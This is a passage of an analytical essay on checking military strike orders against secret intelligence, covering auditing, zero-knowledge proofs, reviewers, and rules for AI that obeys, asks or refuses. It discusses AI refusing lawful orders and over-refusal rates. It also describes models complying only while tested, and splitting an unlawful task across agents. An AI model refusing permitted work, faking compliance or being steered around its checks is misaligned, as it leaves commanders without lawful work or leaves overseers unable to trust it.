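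Krishnaram Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that earlier researchers had overlooked this, and that attackers could use it to expose a large share of the people in some databases. In 2005 Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed *simulatable auditing*, in which the database decides whether to refuse a question using only that question and the questions and answers the user has already seen. In the salary example, it would refuse the second question whatever the first two people earned, because one possible answer would reveal the third person's salary.

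Under the test described in lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, an outside program without access to the data must be able to predict every refusal such a system makes. Users learn nothing new from a refusal they could have predicted themselves.

For target 417, this protection would defeat the purpose of the review. Unlike a database's refusal to answer a query, a reviewer's refusal to attest is itself the answer, and it is useful only because it depends on the secret. If an outsider could predict all her decisions from the orders alone, her reading the files would add nothing.

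The method could still help decide which requests she accepts for review. A program that looks only at the requests could reject implausibly shaped strike areas, or repeated proposals for overlapping areas. Those rejections would reveal nothing about the families and would block the spy's four-step search.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes a system that works out exactly what each refusal has revealed and accounts for it in later decisions. A reviewer could similarly keep a record of what her verdicts have revealed. But when the record showed that one more honest verdict would expose the families, she would have to choose between exposing them and approving a strike that might kill them. Her best option would be to ask a superior to cancel the strike for an apparently unrelated reason.

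### Making the leak smaller

A cap on the number of verdicts would help if requests were rare. Two yes-or-no verdicts have only four possible combinations, so a spy with sixteen squares to search could not count on narrowing them to fewer than four. But a cap strict enough to hide the location of one house would be too low to allow a legal check on every strike in a campaign as fast as the American one in Iran.

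The reviewer could instead withhold attestations for the whole block of C1, D1, C2 and D2, so that no series of verdicts shows which of the four squares the families are in. Planners would then lose the use of the other three squares, which may contain lawful targets. A missing attestation would also be weaker evidence that a strike is unlawful, because she would be withholding some only to hide the families' location.

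Uniform replies hide a legal refusal among cancellations made for other reasons, such as weather, a shortage of aircraft or second thoughts about politics. Suppose commanders cancel 50 strikes for such reasons and 5 because of secret legal facts, and word all 55 cancellations the same way. A reader who sees one of them can infer only about a 9% chance that the reason was a secret legal one. That chance is higher if the same target disappears from the schedule on three clear nights in a row. Timing has to be uniform too, because a verdict that takes an hour longer than usual suggests that the reviewer found something.

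Refusals probably do the most good if the reviewer sends them only upward, to an officer who has both access to the compartment and the authority to cancel the order. The drone unit never receives the order. The US military already sends some difficult cases up the chain of command. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, a strike whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set limit goes to the defense secretary or the president.

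The planners who proposed the strike will notice that it has disappeared, so this method hides the verdict mainly from the people below them. If the order has already gone out, the unit will also notice the recall. If the officer at the top wants the strike to go ahead, a refusal sent up the chain of command may stop with that officer.

### Warheads and marbles

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, while its owner needs to keep the design secret. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that fear of leaks has kept such checks from being used in practice for more than fifty years.

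One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the secret object but shows the inspector only a green or red light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain that the two sides have trouble agreeing on a device because the owner must be sure it does not leak, while the inspector must be sure the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. Complex electronics make both harder to establish.

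An AI reviewer could work behind the same kind of barrier, running on a sealed computer where it reads the compartment's files and releases only a standard form. The agency with the informant would worry that the system might leak secrets, and the drone unit that the result might be rigged.

Glaser and colleagues proposed avoiding the sensitive measurement by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts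 those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

If Alice had put unequal numbers into one pair, Bob would miss it only if he happened to leave that pair uncounted, a one in ten chance.

In the warhead version, neutrons pass through a reference warhead and the object under inspection, and detectors count those that come out. The owner has preloaded both detectors in each pair with the same secret random count. Each detector counts from 0 to 7 then restarts, so a detector that starts at 5 and registers another 4 ends at 1. The final counts look random, but they match if the objects do. In simulations, the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. In slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), the inspector randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the two objects,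 giving 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five.

Physicists have since built parts of this. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the comparison without electronic detectors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a related system whose measuring chain has no digital logic or programmable parts, which leaves fewer places to hide a trick.

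The method does not apply neatly to military orders because it tests whether two objects are the same, and there is no reference strike to compare with target 417. Whether civilian harm would be excessive is also a matter of judgment. However, cryptographers can prove in zero knowledge that a known computer program produced a certain result from a locked set of files. Such a proof could show that the newest report is less than 48 hours old, or that a particular AI reviewer approved the strike after reading a particular file.

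A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve the problem of the sixteen squares either. It hides everything except the verdict, but the spy needs only the verdicts. In a warhead inspection, an honest owner always expects to pass, so passing reveals nothing about the warhead's design. The verdict on a strike depends on the secret intelligence, so it can reveal something about that intelligence.

### What the proofs leave out

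Sealed hardware and signed records are more practical today. Some computer chips can hide a program's data even from the machine's operator and sign a statement identifying the program that ran. Ordinary digital signatures can link the attestation to a named reviewer and reveal any later change to it.

| Method | What it can prove | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who approved the order, and that nobody has altered the text | The reviewer may have been careless or misled |
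| Sealed hardware | Which program read which files, if the chip is sound | The program may judge badly, or someone may have left files out |
| Information barrier | That a device both sides have examined gave this result | Someone may have tampered with it, and the result still leaks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the locked files meet a stated test | The test may be the wrong one, or the files may be false |

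None of these methods shows that the intelligence is true. If an informant lies about the drones, the report can still have a correct date, a valid signature and no alterations. The warhead researchers have the same problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance* (2017) acknowledges in a footnote that every such measurement depends on the reference warhead being authentic, and leaves open how to establish that it is.

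In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which combines several of these tools. It would register each AI system under an identified legal person and turn its mission plan and rules of engagement into signed, machine-readable clauses. A separate component would check each act against the clauses and allow it, deny it or refer it to a person. For selected kinds of attack, several designated officers would each have to approve the use of force separately, so that one compromised component could not authorise it. If the system lost contact, its authority would end at limits of time, area and target type that the commander had set in advance.

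This would suit attestations well. The several-officer rule resembles letting each agency's reviewer block a strike, and expiring authority would deal with the midnight report. AULA would also store a digital fingerprint of the intelligence behind each attack and reject data if its fingerprint or origin failed a check.

Blycha and colleagues present that last feature as a response to the duty to verify targets, and conclude that an attack would rely "only on verified data". "Verified" there can mean only that the data came from the recorded source and nobody changed it. The databases that put the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in the wrong place could have passed such a check. The proposal has no results yet, and it leaves testing in practice as an open question and lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

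### Who controls the reviewer?

An agency that wanted to destroy an empty workshop could appoint a reviewer who approves everything, or show a conscientious reviewer only part of the file. This objection is harder to answer than the technical ones because neither tactic requires broken code, and the attestation would look normal.

The bin Laden review partly supports it. The White House decided which lawyers could know about the raid. When the head of the National Counterterrorism Center suggested including the attorney general, Eric Holder, the national security adviser saw no need, and Holder learned of the raid the day before. emptywheel's *Obama Bypassed OLC on bin Laden Killing* adds that the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel was not among the four lawyers either.

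Just Security rejects the suggestion that the four lawyers were there to provide legal cover, and regards their work as an attempt to keep the operation within the law. That may well be right, but sincere lawyers can still make mistakes, and these four had nobody outside the circle to correct them. Such mistakes can last a long time, as they did in the NSA surveillance programme, whose early legal review rested on one lawyer.

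A White House policy memorandum on direct action against terrorist groups divides the work a little more. The general counsel of the agency that would carry out the operations reviews each country plan, while the National Counterterrorism Center drafts a separate intelligence assessment of the groups the plan would target. The separate assessment helps guard against the agency exaggerating a threat, but the legal reviewer still works for the agency that wants to act.

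Appointing reviewers independently would go further. The Chief Justice chooses the judges of the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, so the agencies that apply to it can't pick a sympathetic one. Strike reviewers could come from outside the command, serve fixed terms and receive cases at random. In the warhead protocol, the inspector makes the random choices so that the inspected party can't.

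A reviewer's independence does little good if the agency still chooses which documents she sees. She needs the right to search for herself, including in an index of every compartment that holds reports about the location. Few agencies would welcome this, but a government that refused it would get only part of the benefit of having a reviewer.

An AI reviewer is easier to control in one respect, because its owner can run it again after an unwelcome answer. If it wrongly approves an unlawful strike 10% of the time, ten independent runs give the owner a 65% chance of at least one approval. Sealed hardware could help by recording every run and releasing only the first result. Armed forces can also test an AI on hundreds of invented files before they appoint it, which few human reviewers would tolerate.

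A reviewer under pressure also needs someone else to tell. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study an organisation that watches which of its parts auditors inspect to infer who complained. They require that any single report change the probability of any pattern of inspections by no more than a small amount, δ. They prove that one natural method, which adds randomness to the choice of inspections, can never outperform completely random auditing by more than δ, so if it protects the whistleblower strongly, it can do little to act on the report.

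An inspection can reveal that someone complained, much as a verdict can leak the intelligence behind it. The risk is greater in a small compartment. If only four lawyers know about an operation, an anonymous complaint has only four suspects. A protected right to complain openly to an outside inspector with access may be more realistic than anonymity.

Outside inspectors could open a random sample of attestations a few months later, without waiting for a complaint, and compare each with the files. If they open 5% and a reviewer has signed twenty false ones, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer has signed only one, the chance is 5%. Audits are therefore better at exposing a corrupt system than a single crime, and they come too late for the people in the workshop. Signed records help because an agency that has locked its file before the strike can't quietly improve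 it afterwards.

Audits would also show how much an attestation is worth. In the earlier example, 8 of 998 orders were unlawful because of hidden facts. Suppose audits show that a reviewer approves 99% of lawful orders and 25% of unlawful ones. An order she attests to then has a 0.2% chance of being unlawful, compared with 0.8% before the review, and an order she doesn't attest to has a 38% chance. If she approves everything the agency sends her, the chance stays at 0.8%.

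## Should an AI without the facts obey, ask or refuse?

Attestations like these are still only a proposal. If an operations officer asked an AI today to turn target 417 into a flight plan, it would have only the order. The people who train and configure the model therefore have to decide in advance whether it should obey, ask or refuse, or whether to keep such orders away from it.

### Four rules

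Under the *obedience rule*, the AI carries out every order that isn't manifestly unlawful. Soldiers follow much the same rule, since they may presume that an order is lawful. The argument for it is that the commander has seen the file, or at least a summary, and the AI has not, so an AI that overruled the commander would replace a better-informed judgment with a worse-informed one. It would also refuse the lawful version of target 417 as often as the unlawful one, because it can't tell them apart. Checks do more good higher in the chain of command, where people have the facts.

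Under the *asking rule*, the AI names the missing fact, asks for it, and goes ahead if it gets an answer. Asking takes little effort, and someone often has the missing fact. At Kunduz, headquarters had the no-strike list while the crew was aiming at the hospital. The rule has to define what counts as an answer. If the AI asks "When did anyone last confirm that the drones were there?", "Within the last 48 hours" counts, but "Yes, proceed" doesn't. In the version considered here, the AI stops if no answer arrives in time.

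The *attestation rule* has the AI refuse any lethal task that arrives without a cleared reviewer's signed statement. One reason to refuse is that a strike can't be undone, whereas a commander can often order a refused strike again. Current models are unreliable at noticing that something is missing, but the rule doesn't depend on that ability because a simple program can check for the signature. The rule would also give armed forces a strong reason to appoint reviewers.

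The *exclusion rule* keeps AI out of the jobs where the question arises, so people would write the flight plans and release the weapons. A person can refuse for a reason that no designer thought of, and can testify about it years later. People also work more slowly, which makes it harder to strike hundreds of targets a day without anyone having time to think about them. But a person who has only a grid reference knows no more about the workshop than an AI does. The rule makes most sense if it still lets software raise an alarm, for instance when a target matches the no-strike list.

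### Why trust an order that you can't check?

Philosophers have long argued about whether soldiers should defer to superiors whose reasons they can't see or don't accept. David Estlund's *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) begins with a jailer who has watched a trial on television. The trial was fair, but the jailer can tell that the jury convicted an innocent man. Estlund thinks the jailer should lock the man up anyway, because a fair court has decided the question of guilt and the jailer's job is to carry out its decision. He would not owe the same obedience to a government that was simply jailing its opponents.

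Under Estlund's honest mistake standard, an order can bind someone who disagrees with it if it comes from a procedure that makes a real and competent effort to get the answer right. Any mistake must also fall within a "range of error". An order has no authority if it would be "not even close" to just even if the authority's stated facts were true, or if the evidence could not reasonably support those facts.

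Most of the article is about wars that are unjust as a whole, but Estlund also considers a single order to attack a civilian whom the authority wrongly, but not too unreasonably, believes to be a combatant. He concludes that the soldier might have to obey, after contesting the order if possible.

Suppose the planners of the strike on target 417 searched every file they could open and asked the agencies for news, but the 7 May report still did not reach them. Their order would be an honest mistake. If the handler's agency had instead withheld the report because it wanted the workshop destroyed, the mistake would not be honest, but the drone unit would receive the same order. Estlund's jailer could watch the trial, but an AI with only the order can't see how the planners chose the target, so it can't tell whether the procedure was honest.

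A later defence of obedience, Estlund's *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), covers only cases that meet five conditions. One is that the commander has already weighed any significant evidence the soldier has. An AI that has only the order meets this condition because it has no evidence of its own. If a drone's camera shows wedding guests next door to the target, the condition is not met until the commander has considered the images.

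Jeff McMahan published the main objection in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* in 2006, a year before Estlund's first article. He accepts that armed forces need a division of moral labour and that classification can deprive the lower ranks of information they need to deliberate. He also agrees that jailers should normally defer to courts, because courts follow an impartial procedure that presumes innocence and is designed to be more reliable than any one person's judgment. But he finds nothing comparable in how governments decide to go to war. If they created such a procedure, he writes, the argument for deference would have considerably more force.

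McMahan also thinks that when an institution fails, the harm should fall on those who run it and benefit from it. A wrongly convicted citizen has at least lived under the protection of the courts, but the family behind the east wall never benefited from the force that is bombing the workshop. McMahan argues that when the victims are outsiders like these, the duties of a role must generally give way to justice, and certainly when the role requires killing the innocent.

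McMahan was writing about going to war. Choosing targets has more in common with a trial, because analysts vet the target, a lawyer advises, and someone estimates the damage. Still, nobody represents the people in the house, and the record of past errors often stays secret. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) raises a further objection, that Estlund does not adequately distinguish the seriously wrong orders that are binding from those that aren't. An AI would need that distinction more than a soldier does, because its designers have to draw it before they know the case.

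Although they disagree, both arguments give an AI a reason to trust an order more if it comes with evidence of how people checked it. A routine claim of approval is weak evidence, and an attestation from an independent reviewer with a known error rate is much stronger. Such an attestation also comes closer to what McMahan means by a procedure that has earned trust.

### One model in every job

Estlund and McMahan both discuss a person making a choice. The argument changes in several ways for an AI, because a few people choose a rule once and every copy of the model then applies it to every order.

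Suppose an order to fire on a peaceful crowd has to pass through twenty people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. Now suppose the order passes through twenty copies of one model instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model's training makes it refuse this kind of order. If all the copies respond alike, the chance of any refusal is only 10%. The true gap is smaller, because real people influence each other and copies of a model can respond differently to different wording. But an army that relies on one model still has much less protection against unforeseen orders than an army of people.

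For orders that someone foresaw, using copies of one model is an advantage, because developers can test it on thousands of cases and correct every copy at once. The best models already refuse nearly all overt requests for help with war crimes, which no army can count on from its conscripts. Copying makes no difference for target 417, because twenty people given the same grid reference couldn't tell what was in the workshop either.

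Copying also weakens one of McMahan's reassurances. Critics feared that armies would lose just wars if soldiers could refuse to fight in wars they thought unjust. McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, replies that it would be hard to find a just war of self-defence that was lost this way. People tend to trust their own side, and they fight hard when an enemy threatens their families. A model has those dispositions only if its training produces them. One bad update could make every copy refuse at the same time, and an enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could trigger it across the whole front.

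Copying an AI that obeys concentrates power in whoever gives the orders, while a refusal rule shifts some of that power to whoever trains the model. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, calls it worrying that private companies make decisions in war that are ultimately the state's responsibility. She was talking about both guardrails and targeting, so her concern applies whether a company makes its model too willing or too reluctant.

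### What scholars and companies propose

Grimal and Pollard make the most ambitious case for refusal in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. They imagine a future AI that constantly verifies the target, reassesses proportionality and checks whether a human decision reflects revenge or self-preservation. It would reject unlawful orders and also lawful ones that contain a human error. Separate systems would each make one determination, and commanders' legal duty to take precautions might require them to use these systems.

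The two lawyers compare this with the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The comparison fits military AI rather well, including the danger of a faulty system. An anti-stall system also has its own sensor for the wing's angle. The proposed AI would need equivalent information about the target, so the proposal gives designers little guidance on what an AI should do without it.

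In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) start with a plainly criminal order. They imagine a president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. O'Keefe et al. want designers to build AI agents that would refuse such orders, as a soldier would have to.

That order explicitly calls for the murder of a senator, so an agent can tell it is unlawful without seeing any secret intelligence. A more careful president could split the task, telling one agent to find a way into the steering software of a certain type of bus and another to send a command at 15:10 on Tuesday. Neither order would be manifestly unlawful, so a law-following agent could unknowingly take part in the murder.

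In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress could require government AI agents to follow the law as a condition of funding and to pass an evaluation before use. Their firmest demand concerns domestic powers, such as surveillance and prosecution. They list how to handle legal uncertainty as an open question. How to handle uncertainty about facts, the difficulty with target 417, would also need an answer.

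In her 2025 critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents but doubts that developers can make them follow it reliably. Models may learn to behave lawfully only while someone is testing them, which she calls "performative compliance". She also warns that a model trained on the letter of a rule may find the nearest loophole. Similarly, a model trained to require an assurance before a strike could learn to accept anything worded like one.

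Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for keeping people in these jobs. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) quotes him telling a New York Times interviewer that constitutional protections in the military depend on people who would hopefully disobey illegal orders. Fully autonomous weapons might remove that protection. The argument is strong for an order to fire on protesters but weaker for target 417, because the human drone crew would have no reason to disobey.

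Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, addresses limited context more directly. The January 2026 version says that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or understand the wider situation, so it may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. It adds that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. It says Claude should generally raise concerns or decline to proceed rather than take more drastic action. This is closest to the asking rule, with refusal as a fallback. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it doesn't settle what a military version would do.

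In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) proposes that officers who see a constitutional danger in a lawful order object in writing and send a copy to an inspector general, while the commander keeps the decision. An officer often sees only part of a larger pattern, and the written record lets someone with a wider view piece it together. An AI's unanswered questions could serve the same purpose. An inspector who saw fifty questions about stale intelligence from one command would learn more than the AI could from any one of them.

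Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine should give reasons when it refuses, and that people should be able to override some refusals. A user could override a refusal based on illegality by accepting liability, but not one based on danger to bystanders, who can't consent to the risk. An unlawful strike is usually both illegal and dangerous to bystanders. For weapons, it seems better to forbid overrides when bystanders are in danger, but armed forces would probably not accept that rule for every strike, since the law permits some harm to civilians.

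### What the US government wants

The US government has mostly asked for models that refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final version, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon also says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, but not that it got them.

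OpenAI's contract, signed on February 27, 2026, covers classified networks. OpenAI says it secured limits on autonomous killing and domestic spying, but The Intercept reports that the wording still allows any use the government considers legal. Such "lawful use" terms settle who decides whether a use is lawful. They don't help a model that can't tell which version of target 417 it has received, and the government may sincerely believe that both versions are lawful.

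President Trump went further on June 5, 2026, with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which requires that AI in national security be "steerable, and controllable." Under the memorandum, no company may be able to block or disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change one without the government's approval. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems respect the chain of command. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, subject to waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

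The memorandum defines that chain as people exercising authority to accomplish "a lawful objective". It doesn't mention AI refusing orders, or what a system should do when it can't tell whether an objective is lawful. It is mainly concerned with limits that companies impose. The department could probably adopt the asking rule or the attestation rule without violating the memorandum, since a model that stops for a signature is still under control if an officer chose that setting. A supplier that built in the same rule without approval would have a much weaker case for compliance.

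In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Ellen Nohle, a legal adviser at the IHL Centre, proposes giving human soldiers a legal right to refuse orders that exceed a government's war powers. She cites research showing that people tend to obey too much even when they have no legal duty to do so. If she is right, making models more obedient than soldiers would add to a problem that armies already have.

### What each rule rewards

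Planners will adapt to whichever rule the AI follows. Under the obedience rule, a planner who knows that the drones have left gains by omitting this from the order, and doesn't have to lie to do it. The AI treats the omission as normal, and an investigator later finds only a short order that looks like all the others. Honest planners have no reason to include more either, because adding a line takes time and gains them nothing.

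If the AI refuses whenever facts are missing, a planner with a real informant must expose the source, give up a lawful strike, or write "target confirmed by several means" and hope that this is enough. A dishonest planner can easily write the same sentence, so a refusal rule that accepts unsupported assurances helps planners who lie and puts those who honestly protect a source at a disadvantage.

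Attestations reduce this problem if lying is risky. If auditors open 5% of attestations and always recognise a false one, signing a false one is worth the risk unless the penalty is more than twenty times what the signer gains from the strike. The threat of a ruined career may deter a reviewer who gains little, but it may not deter one whose commander controls promotions and badly wants the target destroyed.

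The asking rule has a modest advantage here. A planner can leave out a fact without saying anything false, but an answer such as "confirmed within 48 hours" is a statement that someone can check. Under American military law, knowingly signing a false official record with intent to deceive is an offence. The AI should therefore ask for specific facts, record who answered, and send the record to someone outside the command. A planner who doesn't know about the 7 May report will still give a wrong answer in good faith, unless the question prompts a call to the agencies.

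Rules that single out lethal tasks also encourage people to disguise them. An officer who expects a refusal can ask for a route and a fuel load without mentioning the bomb, much as Vals AI's testers got what they asked for by claiming an innocent purpose. The exclusion rule has the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether planning fuel for a strike aircraft counts as part of the strike. Attaching the signature check to the weapon's release would be safer, because an officer can't disguise that step as routine planning.

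### What the mistakes cost

The thousand-order example, with its eight hidden violations among 998 orders, allows a rough comparison of obeying, asking and refusing. If we assume all 998 are strike orders, we can count a wrongful strike as 500 points of harm, a wrongful refusal as 50 and a delay as 1. A wrongful refusal counts as harm because car bombs from a factory that wasn't destroyed can kill people too.

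Under the obedience rule, all eight unlawful strikes go ahead. Under the asking rule, the AI questions the 54.3 orders that lack a record of a search for civilians. Assume it gets a good answer for 90% of the lawful ones and its questions stop half of the unlawful ones. Half may be generous, because current models choose their questions badly. Under the attestation rule, the reviewer from the earlier example checks every order and approves 99% of the lawful ones and 25% of the unlawful ones. Under the exclusion rule, assume people replace the AI, work more slowly and obey as it would have.

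| Rule | Unlawful strikes carried out | Lawful strikes blocked | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking | 5.6 | 4.95 | 54.3 |
| Attestation | 2 | 9.9 | 998 |
| Exclusion | 8 | 0 | 998 |

The next table gives the total penalty in points for three cases. The first uses the penalties above. The second sets delay at 5 points, as when a target is about to move, and the third sets a wrongful refusal at 500, as when the target is about to kill as many people as a wrongful strike would.

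| Rule | Ordinary prices | Costly delay | Costly refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Asking | 3,102 | 3,319 | 5,329 |
| Attestation | 2,493 | 6,485 | 6,948 |
| Exclusion | 4,998 | 8,990 | 4,998 |

Attestation does the least harm under the ordinary weights, asking does the least when delay is very harmful, and obedience does the least when a wrongful refusal is as bad as a wrongful strike. The weights are invented, and people will disagree about them. Still, the table shows that someone who favours one rule for every order is making a strong assumption about how much harm delays and refusals do.

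Much of the penalty for attestation comes from delay, which planners can often avoid. The reviewer of target 417 signed at 19:30 for a strike at 02:40, so her check did not delay it. If every review finished in time, the attestation rule would incur 1,495 penalty points at the ordinary weights. If an armed force adopted the rule before it had any reviewers, the AI would refuse all 990 lawful strikes, for a penalty of 49,500 points. If a reviewer approved everything, the penalty would be 4,998 points, which is worse than plain obedience because the delays would achieve nothing.

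The exclusion rule does badly here only because of the assumption that people obey as readily as the AI. If people stopped two of the eight unlawful strikes, the rule would match obedience under the ordinary weighting of errors, and if they stopped five, it would roughly match attestation. A crew that can see the target might manage that, but an officer typing coordinates probably wouldn't.

Even a small number of refusals may do a lot of harm. Johns and colleagues found that models rarely refused questions about military law (Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7%), but that refusals tended to cluster in high-consequence matters such as whom troops may attack and how they must treat detainees. If the average harm per refusal is set at 50, a few refusals could still do far more harm than that.

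The comparison also depends on the number of hidden violations. With the ordinary penalties, asking has a lower total penalty than obeying once about two of the 998 orders are unlawful, and attestation does once about four are. Nobody knows the real number, and the rule the AI follows may change it. If the obedience rule encouraged planners to hide more, and the eight unlawful orders became twelve, its total penalty would rise to 6,000.

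These figures support different rules for different strikes. For a planned target like 417, the AI could reasonably refuse unless it receives an attestation. For a target that appears suddenly, it could ask one specific question and wait briefly for the answer. When troops are under fire, it could obey unless its own sensors show civilians. Someone other than the planner would need to decide which strikes are urgent. At Baghuz, the task force skipped the usual review because it treated its strike as self-defence.
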